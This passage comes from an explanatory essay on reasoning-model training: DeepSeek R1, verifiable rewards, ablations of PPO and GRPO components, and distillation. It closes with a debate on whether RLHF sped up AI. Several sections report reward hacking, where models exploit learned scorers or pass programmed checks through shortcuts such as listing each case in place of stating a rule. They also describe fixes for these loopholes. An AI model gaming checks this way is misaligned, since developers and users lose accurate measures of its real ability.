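DeepSeek also tried process reward models while developing R1, and gave up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* names three obstacles. General reasoning does not divide neatly into steps. The correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be too poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy will exploit any learned scorer it trains against, so the team would have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes computing time and complicates the whole system.

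Long chains of thought make the second obstacle worse. The paper points out, when discussing critics, that a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor predictor of the final result. The same must be true of step scores. Process reward models were designed for short solutions in which every line should be right. A model that makes an error, writes "wait" and corrects itself has done something useful, but under the multiplication rule that Lightman's team used, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

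DeepSeek gives no scores for its failed attempts and says they don't prove the approach unworkable. It found that a process reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is what OpenAI had built its own model to do. During large-scale reinforcement learning, however, DeepSeek found that the model's benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

The paper cites the experiment by Gao and colleagues for the claim that policies exploit learned rewards. RLHF research therefore contributed to R1-Zero's reward as a warning about this problem. DeepSeek had also seen the problem in a run against R1's helpfulness model, where the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

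*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection more generally. It argues that a process reward model predicts what a program would check, and so reintroduces at each step the weakness that RLVR had removed from the final answer.

### Checks have loopholes too

A program can also reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required them to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The check tested only whether the model's output sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, took the shortcut of listing each train's direction separately, which passes the check without stating a rule. The team did not find this shortcut in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not trained with RLVR. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other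 ways, but the same contrast appears across models from several developers, so RLVR is a likely cause.

Checks can also reject good answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two expressions were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's judgment in 94% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't give the checker's overall error rate. The paper also found rule-based checkers fragile on answers like matrices and piecewise functions.

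Over-optimization can therefore occur with programmed checks as well as learned rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the average reward from a faulty check while lowering the share of correct answers. It also proves that even a complete record of the training run does not help detect the errors, so someone has to audit a sample of answers by other means. Programmed checks are still easier to fix, because a developer who finds a loophole can read the code and close it, whereas a reward model's mistakes are scattered and hard to predict.

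Some developers have closed such loopholes with a learned preference reward model, as used in RLHF. For example, a model asked for a product description that uses the word "light" three times could pass the check by writing only that word three times. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that guarded against this kind of trick by adding a preference reward model to the check. This reuses part of RLHF directly, and it takes extra memory and computation because the reward model has to run throughout training.

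### Scoring answers that no program can check

DeepSeek left proofs out of the training problems for R1, released in January 2025, because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. That July, an experimental OpenAI model wrote full proofs in ordinary language for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers behind the model, says that earlier reasoning models were good at tasks that are easy to verify. She credits much of the new result to "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", but doesn't explain how the grading worked.

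Published work on this problem has mostly turned to generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Moonshot's second scorer for Kimi k1.5 was an early example, although it had a reference answer to compare with. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 system that does the same for single steps. For proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer that reads only ordinary language, using step labels that come from the proof checker Lean instead of from people. All three scorers judge correctness, and they keep little from RLHF beyond the idea of a learned reward.

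Rubric scoring, which DeepSeek-V3.2 uses for general requests, is closer to human preferences. A language model marks each answer against a list of criteria. A rubric for an explanation of opportunity cost might award points for defining the term correctly, giving a concrete example, and naming the alternative that a person gives up. Like preference data, the criteria describe what people want, but they are written in advance for each prompt, so the developer does not need thousands of pairwise choices.

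Aggarwal and colleagues go furthest towards combining the two traditions. They use RLVR to train a language model as a judge, rewarding verdicts that a program can confirm. The judge then compares several answers to the same prompt, and its comparisons become the reward for the policy. They report that this method beats both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and RLVR with rule-based checks, on mathematics and physics problems and on instructions with no checkable answer. A judge trained on-policy, meaning on the kind of answers it would score, also beat a much larger model that they only prompted to judge.

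Like RLHF, this method trains a scorer, uses it to compare answers, and trains the policy on the result. RLHF also updated the scorer as the policy changed, as when Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training in 2017. But here the scorer is a judge whose skill comes from RLVR and from its ability to reason, so by 2026 techniques were passing from reasoning training back into preference training. Human preferences can still enter through the judge's training data, because when a prompt has no right answer, a program can check a verdict only against what some person or model preferred.

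| Scorer | Source of the labels | What it predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model | human rankings | preference | reward for PPO |
| Verifier of Cobbe and colleagues | answer checks | correct solution | picking the best sample |
| Process reward model of Lightman and colleagues | human step labels | correct step | picking the best sample |
| Math-Shepherd | answer checks on continuations | step that can lead to the answer | picking the best sample, reward for PPO |
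| R1's helpfulness model | comparisons by DeepSeek-V3 | preference | reward for GRPO, last 400 steps |
| Judge of Aggarwal and colleagues | verdicts a program can confirm | better answer | reward for the policy |

Only the first row combines human preferences with reinforcement learning. The later scorers reuse the reward model's form much more than its training data.

### How far R1-Zero's result reaches

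R1-Zero reached its mathematics and coding scores without a learned reward, so a reward model was unnecessary for problems like these. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems with checkable answers, and the model did poorly on other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model and ordinary post-training, scored 70.0.

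The missing reward model explains only part of that gap, because R1-Zero had no SFT either. R1 reached 62.1 by the end of its third stage, before any preference reward model had scored its answers, and 87.6 after the fourth stage, which added those models. Some of the improvement on such tests may also come from teaching to the test, because the helpfulness model was trained on choices V3 made using the judging prompt from ArenaHard, another of the benchmarks on which R1 improved most.

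The learned reward model was unnecessary where answers can be checked, but R1-Zero is not evidence that it was unnecessary for other tasks. DeepSeek itself describes reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as an unsolved problem, and for those tasks it relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

The range of answers that can be checked has grown. A judge with a reference answer can now assess expressions that a rule-based checker can't. DeepSeek left out proofs in January 2025, but OpenAI could handle them by July. But each extension so far has depended on better ways of judging correctness, and RLHF's preference data does little to provide these.

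Learned reward models were not needed to produce the reasoning ability that made these models famous. This inherited method may also have delayed DeepSeek, whose researchers spent much of 2024 expecting progress from better neural rewards and made their breakthrough after dropping them. The case of o1 remains open, since OpenAI may have trained it against the learned scoring function mentioned in its announcement. If so, that function most likely derives from the mathematics verifiers of 2021 and 2023, which learned to recognize correct work, rather than from the reward model that made InstructGPT agreeable to its labelers.

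## Experiments that remove or replace the inherited parts

R1-Zero worked without a learned reward model, a critic or any SFT, but one successful run isn't enough to tell how each omission affected the result. That requires training the same model twice and changing one thing. Since 2024, researchers have run such experiments on most of the parts that reasoning training inherited from RLHF. They usually wanted a better training recipe and had little interest in where the parts came from, so they tested some parts far more thoroughly than others.

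### The critic

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did much worse than GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO code, but nearly matched it when $\lambda$ was 1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team preferred GRPO because it works without tuning $\lambda$ or using a second network.

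The default $\lambda$ of 0.95 fails on long answers because the direct influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token being updated. In a 50-token summary, a typical RLHF answer, the first token still receives about 8% of that influence. The share falls to 0.6% a hundred tokens from the end, so in a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the updates to nearly all tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

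In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model used in several of these experiments. They first ran PPO much as RLHF teams did, with $\lambda$ at 0.95, clipping at 0.2 and a critic initialized from a reward model. The trained model scored 5 on AIME 2024. Its answers had become short, and it no longer reasoned before giving them.

Part of the trouble was that the critic started as a reward model, which learns to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it predicts more and more reward as an answer goes on, so every token looks like an improvement whatever it contributes. The team's main remedy was to train the critic for 50 steps on the real outcomes of a fixed policy before training the policy. With this and six further changes, the score reached 60. The team then removed the changes one at a time.

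| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO with RLHF-style settings | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without a $\lambda$ that rises with answer length | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
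| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Starting the critic from a reward model is an RLHF practice that goes back to InstructGPT. It had given the best GSM8K score in Tülu 3, where answers were at most 2,048 tokens long, but the same practice nearly ruined training when answers were long.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Jingcheng Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the critic with a simpler setup. The critic started from the base model with a new, randomly initialized output layer, and $\lambda$ was set to 1, which makes PPO's advantage the same as REINFORCE's with a learned baseline. On Qwen2.5-32B, this reached 48.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model. The scores were closer on 500 MATH problems (92.2 and 91.6) and on GPQA Diamond (55.5 and 55.0).

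The team also reports needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of its roughly 1,200 steps used 8,192 answers. If DeepSeek's run used batches of 512 answers, as R1-Zero did, the open run sampled nearly twice as many answers in total. The comparison is good evidence that a critic does no harm when set up properly, but it does little to show that a critic saves work.

To test whether critics predict accurately, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced the critic with repeated sampling in *VinePPO*. They sampled nine continuations of each partial solution and used the share that reached the right answer as the prediction, much as Math-Shepherd had done to label steps. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, that step gets an advantage of 5/9, or about 0.56.

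The VinePPO experiments trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with 64 training answers per question for every method. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and the leave-one-out method on both datasets. On the small model, its iterations were up to five times slower than PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time. On the large model, its iterations were up to twice as slow, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time.

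PPO's critic looked well trained by the usual statistic, but when Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether it could identify the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. That the critic was so poor at evaluating individual steps may explain why GRPO, which drops it, loses so little by treating every token in an answer alike. Sampling nine continuations per step is practical for short solutions but would take far more compute for a chain of thought with hundreds of steps.

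### The KL penalty

Of the inherited parts, RLHF research did most to adapt the KL penalty to large language models, and mathematics runs do well without it. Open-Reasoner-Zero compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: one trained with the penalty inside the reward, as in InstructGPT, one with the penalty as a separate loss term, as in GRPO, and one with neither. The version with neither had the best average score and the steadiest growth in answer length. A second set of tests, on a Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned on long solutions, also favored dropping the separate loss term.

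Removing the penalty also removes the reference model, which leaves GRPO with a single large network when a program does the checking.

The DAPO recipe leaves out the KL penalty for much the same reason that DeepSeek gave for weakening it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) began their experiments from a version of GRPO without the penalty, citing large runs at Mistral and MiniMax that had also omitted it. They later trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours without the penalty and saw no instability.

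Some developers still use the KL penalty, however. NVIDIA's ProRL team kept it when training a small model for a long time and periodically reset the reference model, much as DeepSeek did in R1-Zero. DeepSeek also kept a KL term for V3.2, whose reinforcement learning covered tool use as well as mathematics. DeepSeek reported that the best strength varied by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. This is a developer's practical experience, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that results from mathematics may not carry over to long tasks with tools, where training can go wrong in more ways.

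### Clipping and normalization

The DAPO team started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 30 on AIME 2024, and added its changes one after another.

| Change added | AIME 2024 after the change |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
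| Replace groups that all pass or all fail | 50 |

DeepSeek had scored 47 with GRPO on the same base model. This 17-point gap between two runs of nominally the same algorithm is larger than most of the gaps between algorithms in this literature. Verma also notes that the DAPO paper mentions its weak GRPO baseline, which collapsed during training, almost in passing. A new method's advantage over GRPO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the GRPO baseline was tuned.

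The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Raising the upper clipping limit added 2 points in DAPO, but removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14 points.

Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes two divisions from GRPO. The first divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens while the other has 10,000. GRPO penalizes each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much, so wrong answers tend to get longer during training. The second divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

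In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these choices in one software framework on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both the base models and Alibaba's post-trained versions on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems. On easy problems, most answers soon earn the same reward, so the standard deviation of the rewards becomes tiny and dividing by it produces huge updates. Dropping the division made training steadier on easy problems but made hardly any difference on hard ones.

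Raising the upper clipping limit helped the post-trained models but had no effect on the base models or slightly hurt them. The base models reached the limit on only about 0.3% of tokens, so raising it could have little effect. With the limit at 0.2, the tokens most often clipped in the case study were words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to open a new line of argument. At 0.28, they were mostly words such as "is" and "the". This is a plausible reason why the 0.2 limit discouraged models from trying new approaches, although a list of frequently clipped tokens can't prove it.

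Weighting every token equally showed the opposite pattern, helping the base models, while the post-trained models mostly did better when every answer had equal weight. Liu and colleagues then built a minimal method that uses PPO's clipped loss without a critic. It takes the average reward from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch, and weights all tokens equally. On the base models, this method beat both GRPO and DAPO across six mathematics benchmarks. Every run used Qwen3, so the team warns that other model families may behave differently.

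### Final level or speed

Most of these experiments compare scores at the end of one fairly short run, which mixes up two kinds of improvement. One change may let the model reach a higher level in the end. Another may only get it to the same level sooner. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours separating them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, tested it on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted a curve to the results:

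$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the level the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which half the gain has been made, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. A change that raises $A$ is useful however long the run, while raising only $B$ saves time.

Two changes to the baseline clearly raised the final level, $A$. The first was computing the network's last layer in 32-bit numbers, which raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. This was MiniMax's remedy for the mismatch between the generating and training programs. The second was replacing DAPO's version of clipping with either CISPO or GSPO, both of which reached a much higher level than DAPO's loss. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, caps the weight of a token whose ratio has passed the limit, instead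 of dropping the token as PPO's clipping does. GSPO, from Alibaba, uses one ratio for the whole answer.

Other choices mattered less. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the batch's, or not dividing them at all gave similar results. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt also made little difference, as long as the total number of answers stayed the same. Training reached about the same final performance much faster when generation ran continuously alongside it.

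The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time, hardly any of the choices affected the final level. Going back to DAPO's clipping barely changed it but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoints were equal, a run with four times the midpoint compute would have made 94% of its possible gain with $B$ at 2.01 and 92% with $B$ at 1.77. Even the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one.

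The parts evidently compensate for one another. For example, CISPO is less sensitive to small errors in the ratio, so it needs a precise last layer less. Removing one part at a time from a finished recipe can therefore make each part look dispensable, even when removing several together would do real harm.

Increases in scale, none of which came from RLHF, raised the performance ceiling most reliably. Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) and larger batches both made performance improve more slowly at first but end higher. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

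The distinction between level and speed is less secure than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears late, far beyond the compute budget of most training runs. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the earlier part of training about as well, and it has no final level. In that paper's tests, predictions from either curve were highly reliable for mathematics only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. Khatri's team ran its main recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, but its first round of tests on individual choices mostly ran for about 4,000, so some of its "final levels" are extrapolations.

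### Imitating correct answers instead

Expert iteration, the approach behind STaR, replaces PPO and GRPO altogether and needs no RLHF software.

Alex Havrilla and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, published in March 2024, six months before o1-preview. They trained Llama 2 models on school mathematics using both methods and a third that gives the model a target reward. All three performed about equally well, though expert iteration was best in most cases. Expert iteration needed about as many samples as PPO, at most around a million. The team's explanation was that neither method explored much beyond the solutions the fine-tuned model could already produce.

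The paper describes the work as inspired by the success of RLHF, but RLHF's algorithm had no advantage in the experiment.

A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had applied expert iteration to PaLM 2 models using ReST-EM, a method with much the same loop as STaR. ReST-EM beat fine-tuning on human solutions on MATH and on programming problems, but further rounds could lead to overfitting.

Kazemnejad and colleagues saw the same weakness in ReST-EM when they compared it with VinePPO. Given the same number of sampled answers, ReST-EM kept improving on the training problems, but its accuracy on new ones fell behind. One likely reason is that expert iteration doesn't penalize wrong answers. DeepSeek had already named this penalty as one of GRPO's advantages in early 2024.

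While developing R1, DeepSeek also tried and abandoned a more elaborate kind of imitation, modelled on AlphaZero. The model split its answers into parts, and a search guided by a value network explored different continuations. Training on the results was supposed to improve both the model and the value network. But text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves, and limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train well enough to guide each step, much the same difficulty that other teams had with the critic.

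Expert iteration can therefore replace PPO on school problems with short solutions. These experiments don't show how well it would work with long chains of thought.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation looks like the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1's third stage, without any reinforcement learning. It also trained the same base model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

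| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| 500 MATH problems | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by almost 26 points on AIME. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 on that exam, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3.

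OpenThoughts 3, an open project from 2025, ran more than a thousand experiments on how to choose questions and teachers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples, again without reinforcement learning on the student. The model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

Distillation moves the need for reinforcement learning to an earlier model, the teacher that writes the examples. OpenThoughts 3 took its solutions from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek took most of its own from an intermediate version of R1. The student learns from these examples when to check a result or abandon an approach, which the teacher learned by trial and error. The student also depends indirectly on whatever RLHF contributed to the teacher.

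In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher, which must also already be able to reason, supplies a target for each token. According to Verma, the Qwen team reached a leading mathematics score this way with about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

Training a student without a teacher model would require long, exploratory reasoning written by people. OpenAI's researchers found before o1 that such writing is scarce. The results show that a student can learn this behavior without any of the RLHF machinery, but not how the first teacher could have learned it.

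### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies come closest to removing all the inherited machinery at once while still learning from a reward. Xin Qiu and colleagues applied the method to whole language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). The program makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and lets every copy answer the same problems. It then moves the original model towards the noise that did well:

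$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $Z_i$ is the reward of copy $i$ after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO rescales rewards the same way, but across answers from one model rather than across copies of the model. The method uses no critic, probability ratio, clipping or KL penalty, and it never computes a gradient.

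With only 30 copies, the team outperformed PPO and GRPO on the number game Countdown, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that random changes to billions of parameters would almost never help. A second group's paper, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), introduced a way to generate and store the noise with less compute and memory, and reported reasoning results competitive with GRPO's on a different type of network.

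These experiments weaken the case that policy gradients were the only way to learn from checked answers. But they used small models and mostly simple tasks, so they don't show that evolution strategies could have produced R1-Zero. The basic method was also already available at the time. OpenAI researchers promoted it for games and simulated robots in 2017, the same year that PPO was published and deep networks were first trained on human preferences.

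### Each part and its best substitute

| Part | Origin | Effect of removing or replacing it | Best substitute tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preferences | RLHF, 2017 | none apparent on checkable problems | a checking program |
| Critic | early 1980s | little loss, often a gain over a badly set critic | group average, or sampled continuations |
| Starting the critic from a reward model | RLHF practice | large gain on long answers | base model with a new output layer, or training the critic first |
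| $\lambda$ of 0.95 | general PPO practice, passed on by RLHF | large gain on long answers | 1, or a value that rises with length |
| KL penalty | 2016, adapted by RLHF | small gain in mathematics, unclear for tool use | none, or a reference that moves |
| Clipping at 0.2 | PPO, 2017 | gain in some recipes, nothing in others | CISPO's capped weights |
| Division by the standard deviation | GRPO, 2024 | steadier on easy problems, otherwise little | the batch's standard deviation |
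| PPO or GRPO as a whole | PPO 2017, GRPO 2024 | little or no loss on school problems, untested on the largest runs | expert iteration, evolution strategies |

Teams training reasoning models saw the two largest gains in the table when they stopped using settings that had worked well for RLHF teams for years.

### Why tests after o1 may mislead

Apart from the work with Llama 2 and PaLM 2, nearly all these experiments used models released in the second half of 2024 or later, mostly from the Qwen family. These models, like V3's base model, may have picked up some reasoning habits from chatbot text in pretraining. If so, almost any method that rewards correct answers will bring those habits out, and every part of the method will look replaceable.

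In an extreme example, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025). Its score on 500 MATH problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. If a part is unnecessary whenever a model improves almost as much without it, the Qwen result would imply that this model hardly needs the reward.

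DeepSeek ran one test on a base model that could not have been trained on a public reasoning model's output. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as evidence that the reasoning came from the reinforcement learning. However, the base model's training data could still have included text from ordinary chatbots.

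In DeepSeek's first attempts, a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model made no real progress on AIME, and their answers became more repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The 230-billion-parameter model appears to have been DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, so at least one base model older than o1 was good enough for this kind of training.

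Removing a part from a recipe that works also differs from searching for a recipe without that part. By 2025, a team that dropped the KL penalty knew from R1 what a successful run looked like, so it could tell whether a failure came from a bad setting or an idea that couldn't work. A team in 2023 had no such example, and a penalty that slowed learning slightly but prevented collapse might have helped it a great deal. But the inherited defaults could also have misled that team. If it had tried long reasoning with a critic taken from a reward model and $\lambda$ at 0.95, it might have got something like VAPO's score of 5 and concluded that reinforcement learning does not teach models to reason.

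The Llama 2 experiments come closest to a test under 2023 conditions, since those models came out in July 2023. Replacing PPO with expert iteration did not reduce performance in these experiments. But neither method produced long, self-correcting reasoning like R1-Zero's, so the experiments can't show which parts a team would have needed to produce it with such a model.

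## Would reasoning models have come later without the human-feedback work?

The evidence on timing is mostly dates and the judgement of people close to the work. The most detailed argument was in early 2023, between Paul Christiano, who started OpenAI's research on human feedback, and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. They were arguing about chatbots, more than a year and a half before o1-preview, but much of what they said is also relevant to reasoning models.

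### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

Christiano had worked on RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. Critics said the work had mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix the obvious problems. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it.

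In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and that this might have made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but he called both wild guesses.

Habryka was baffled that anyone could say this just after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that it had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF.

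Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT's underlying model was much stronger than GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, and anyone could try it. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected that GPT-4 would have surprised them if ChatGPT had not.

They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano expected that John Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and produced RLHF or something equally good. Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no ties to Christiano, and said the only other laboratory with an RLHF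 system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

He overlooked DeepMind, which had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. But Sparrow's senior author was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model feedback team before moving to DeepMind. The early spread of RLHF therefore depended heavily on a small group of people. This supports Habryka's view, though it doesn't show how long others would have taken.

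### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable and asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind. Habryka estimated $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, counting AI spending inside companies such as Google. He thought the success or failure of products could change that total by $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that change to have a $10 billion effect. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower total. Once he understood that Habryka meant an increase of 2% to 5%, he said he would probably agree.

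Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the new money sped up AI. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into general AI than most AI spending did, and he worried that more companies would join the race.

These figures describe the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, which implies four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which makes RLHF's share a small part of his one to four weeks. Neither based the conversion from dollars to weeks on a model or data. Their numbers are most useful for showing where they disagreed, and much of the disagreement was about whether ChatGPT needed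 reinforcement learning.

### Was supervised training good enough?

Two OpenAI models offer a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on human demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated highly. It used PPO against a reward model to train text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the two.

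| Test | 002 (supervised) | 003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 Yelp reviews, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| The same reviews, with no examples | well below 003 | over 30% higher than 002, about level with 002's score above |
| Average length of a "one-sentence" summary | 23 words | 42 words |

The RLHF model also wrote rhyming poems on request, which the older model mostly failed to do. When Scale asked both models to explain their classifications, its human judges preferred the newer model's explanation about 75% of the time.

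This fits Christiano's claim of a modest difference in ability, since the older model was slightly more accurate when given examples. It also partly supports Habryka's view, because ordinary users don't put four worked examples in their prompts. Scale supplied OpenAI's human feedback, so it had a commercial interest in showing that RLHF helped. The longer answers could also have influenced the judges. Lambert points out that early preference training tended to make answers longer while only marginally improving their preference rankings.

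The comparison is also limited because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models. The older model had already learned from answers that people rated, so comparing the two tests what PPO and a reward model added, not the value of human feedback in general.

Habryka thought he had found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for aggressive replies. An outside analyst guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. If so, its behavior suggested that supervised training could not produce a commercially viable chatbot. Someone in the discussion replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot, both built without RLHF, did not. The case is weak evidence for either side because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

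In a later forum discussion, a commenter who appears to be Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who led the experiments on over-optimization, goes further than Christiano. He argues that turning a powerful base model into a chatbot did not require RLHF. Several groups were working on instruction tuning at about the same time as InstructGPT, and imitation was an obvious way to do it. Gao credits ChatGPT's success to its interface, since instruction-following GPT-3.5 models were already available to programmers and had not become popular.

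That last argument is less decisive than it looks, because the GPT-3.5 model that had been available for months was text-davinci-002, and the RLHF version had been out for only two days when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI changed the training and the interface at almost the same time, so the public's response can't show which mattered more.

### The same argument about reasoning models

One of Christiano's two main points, that others would have done the work anyway, applies well to reasoning models, because researchers in translation, database search and programming had rewarded models for correct or well-scored outputs without using RLHF. His other point, that imitation works nearly as well, does not apply as well. People had written plenty of good conversations for a chatbot to copy but very few long, self-correcting chains of thought, so the first reasoning models needed some way to learn by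 trial and error. This makes reinforcement learning more important for reasoning models than it was for chatbots, but it doesn't make RLHF more important, because reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF.

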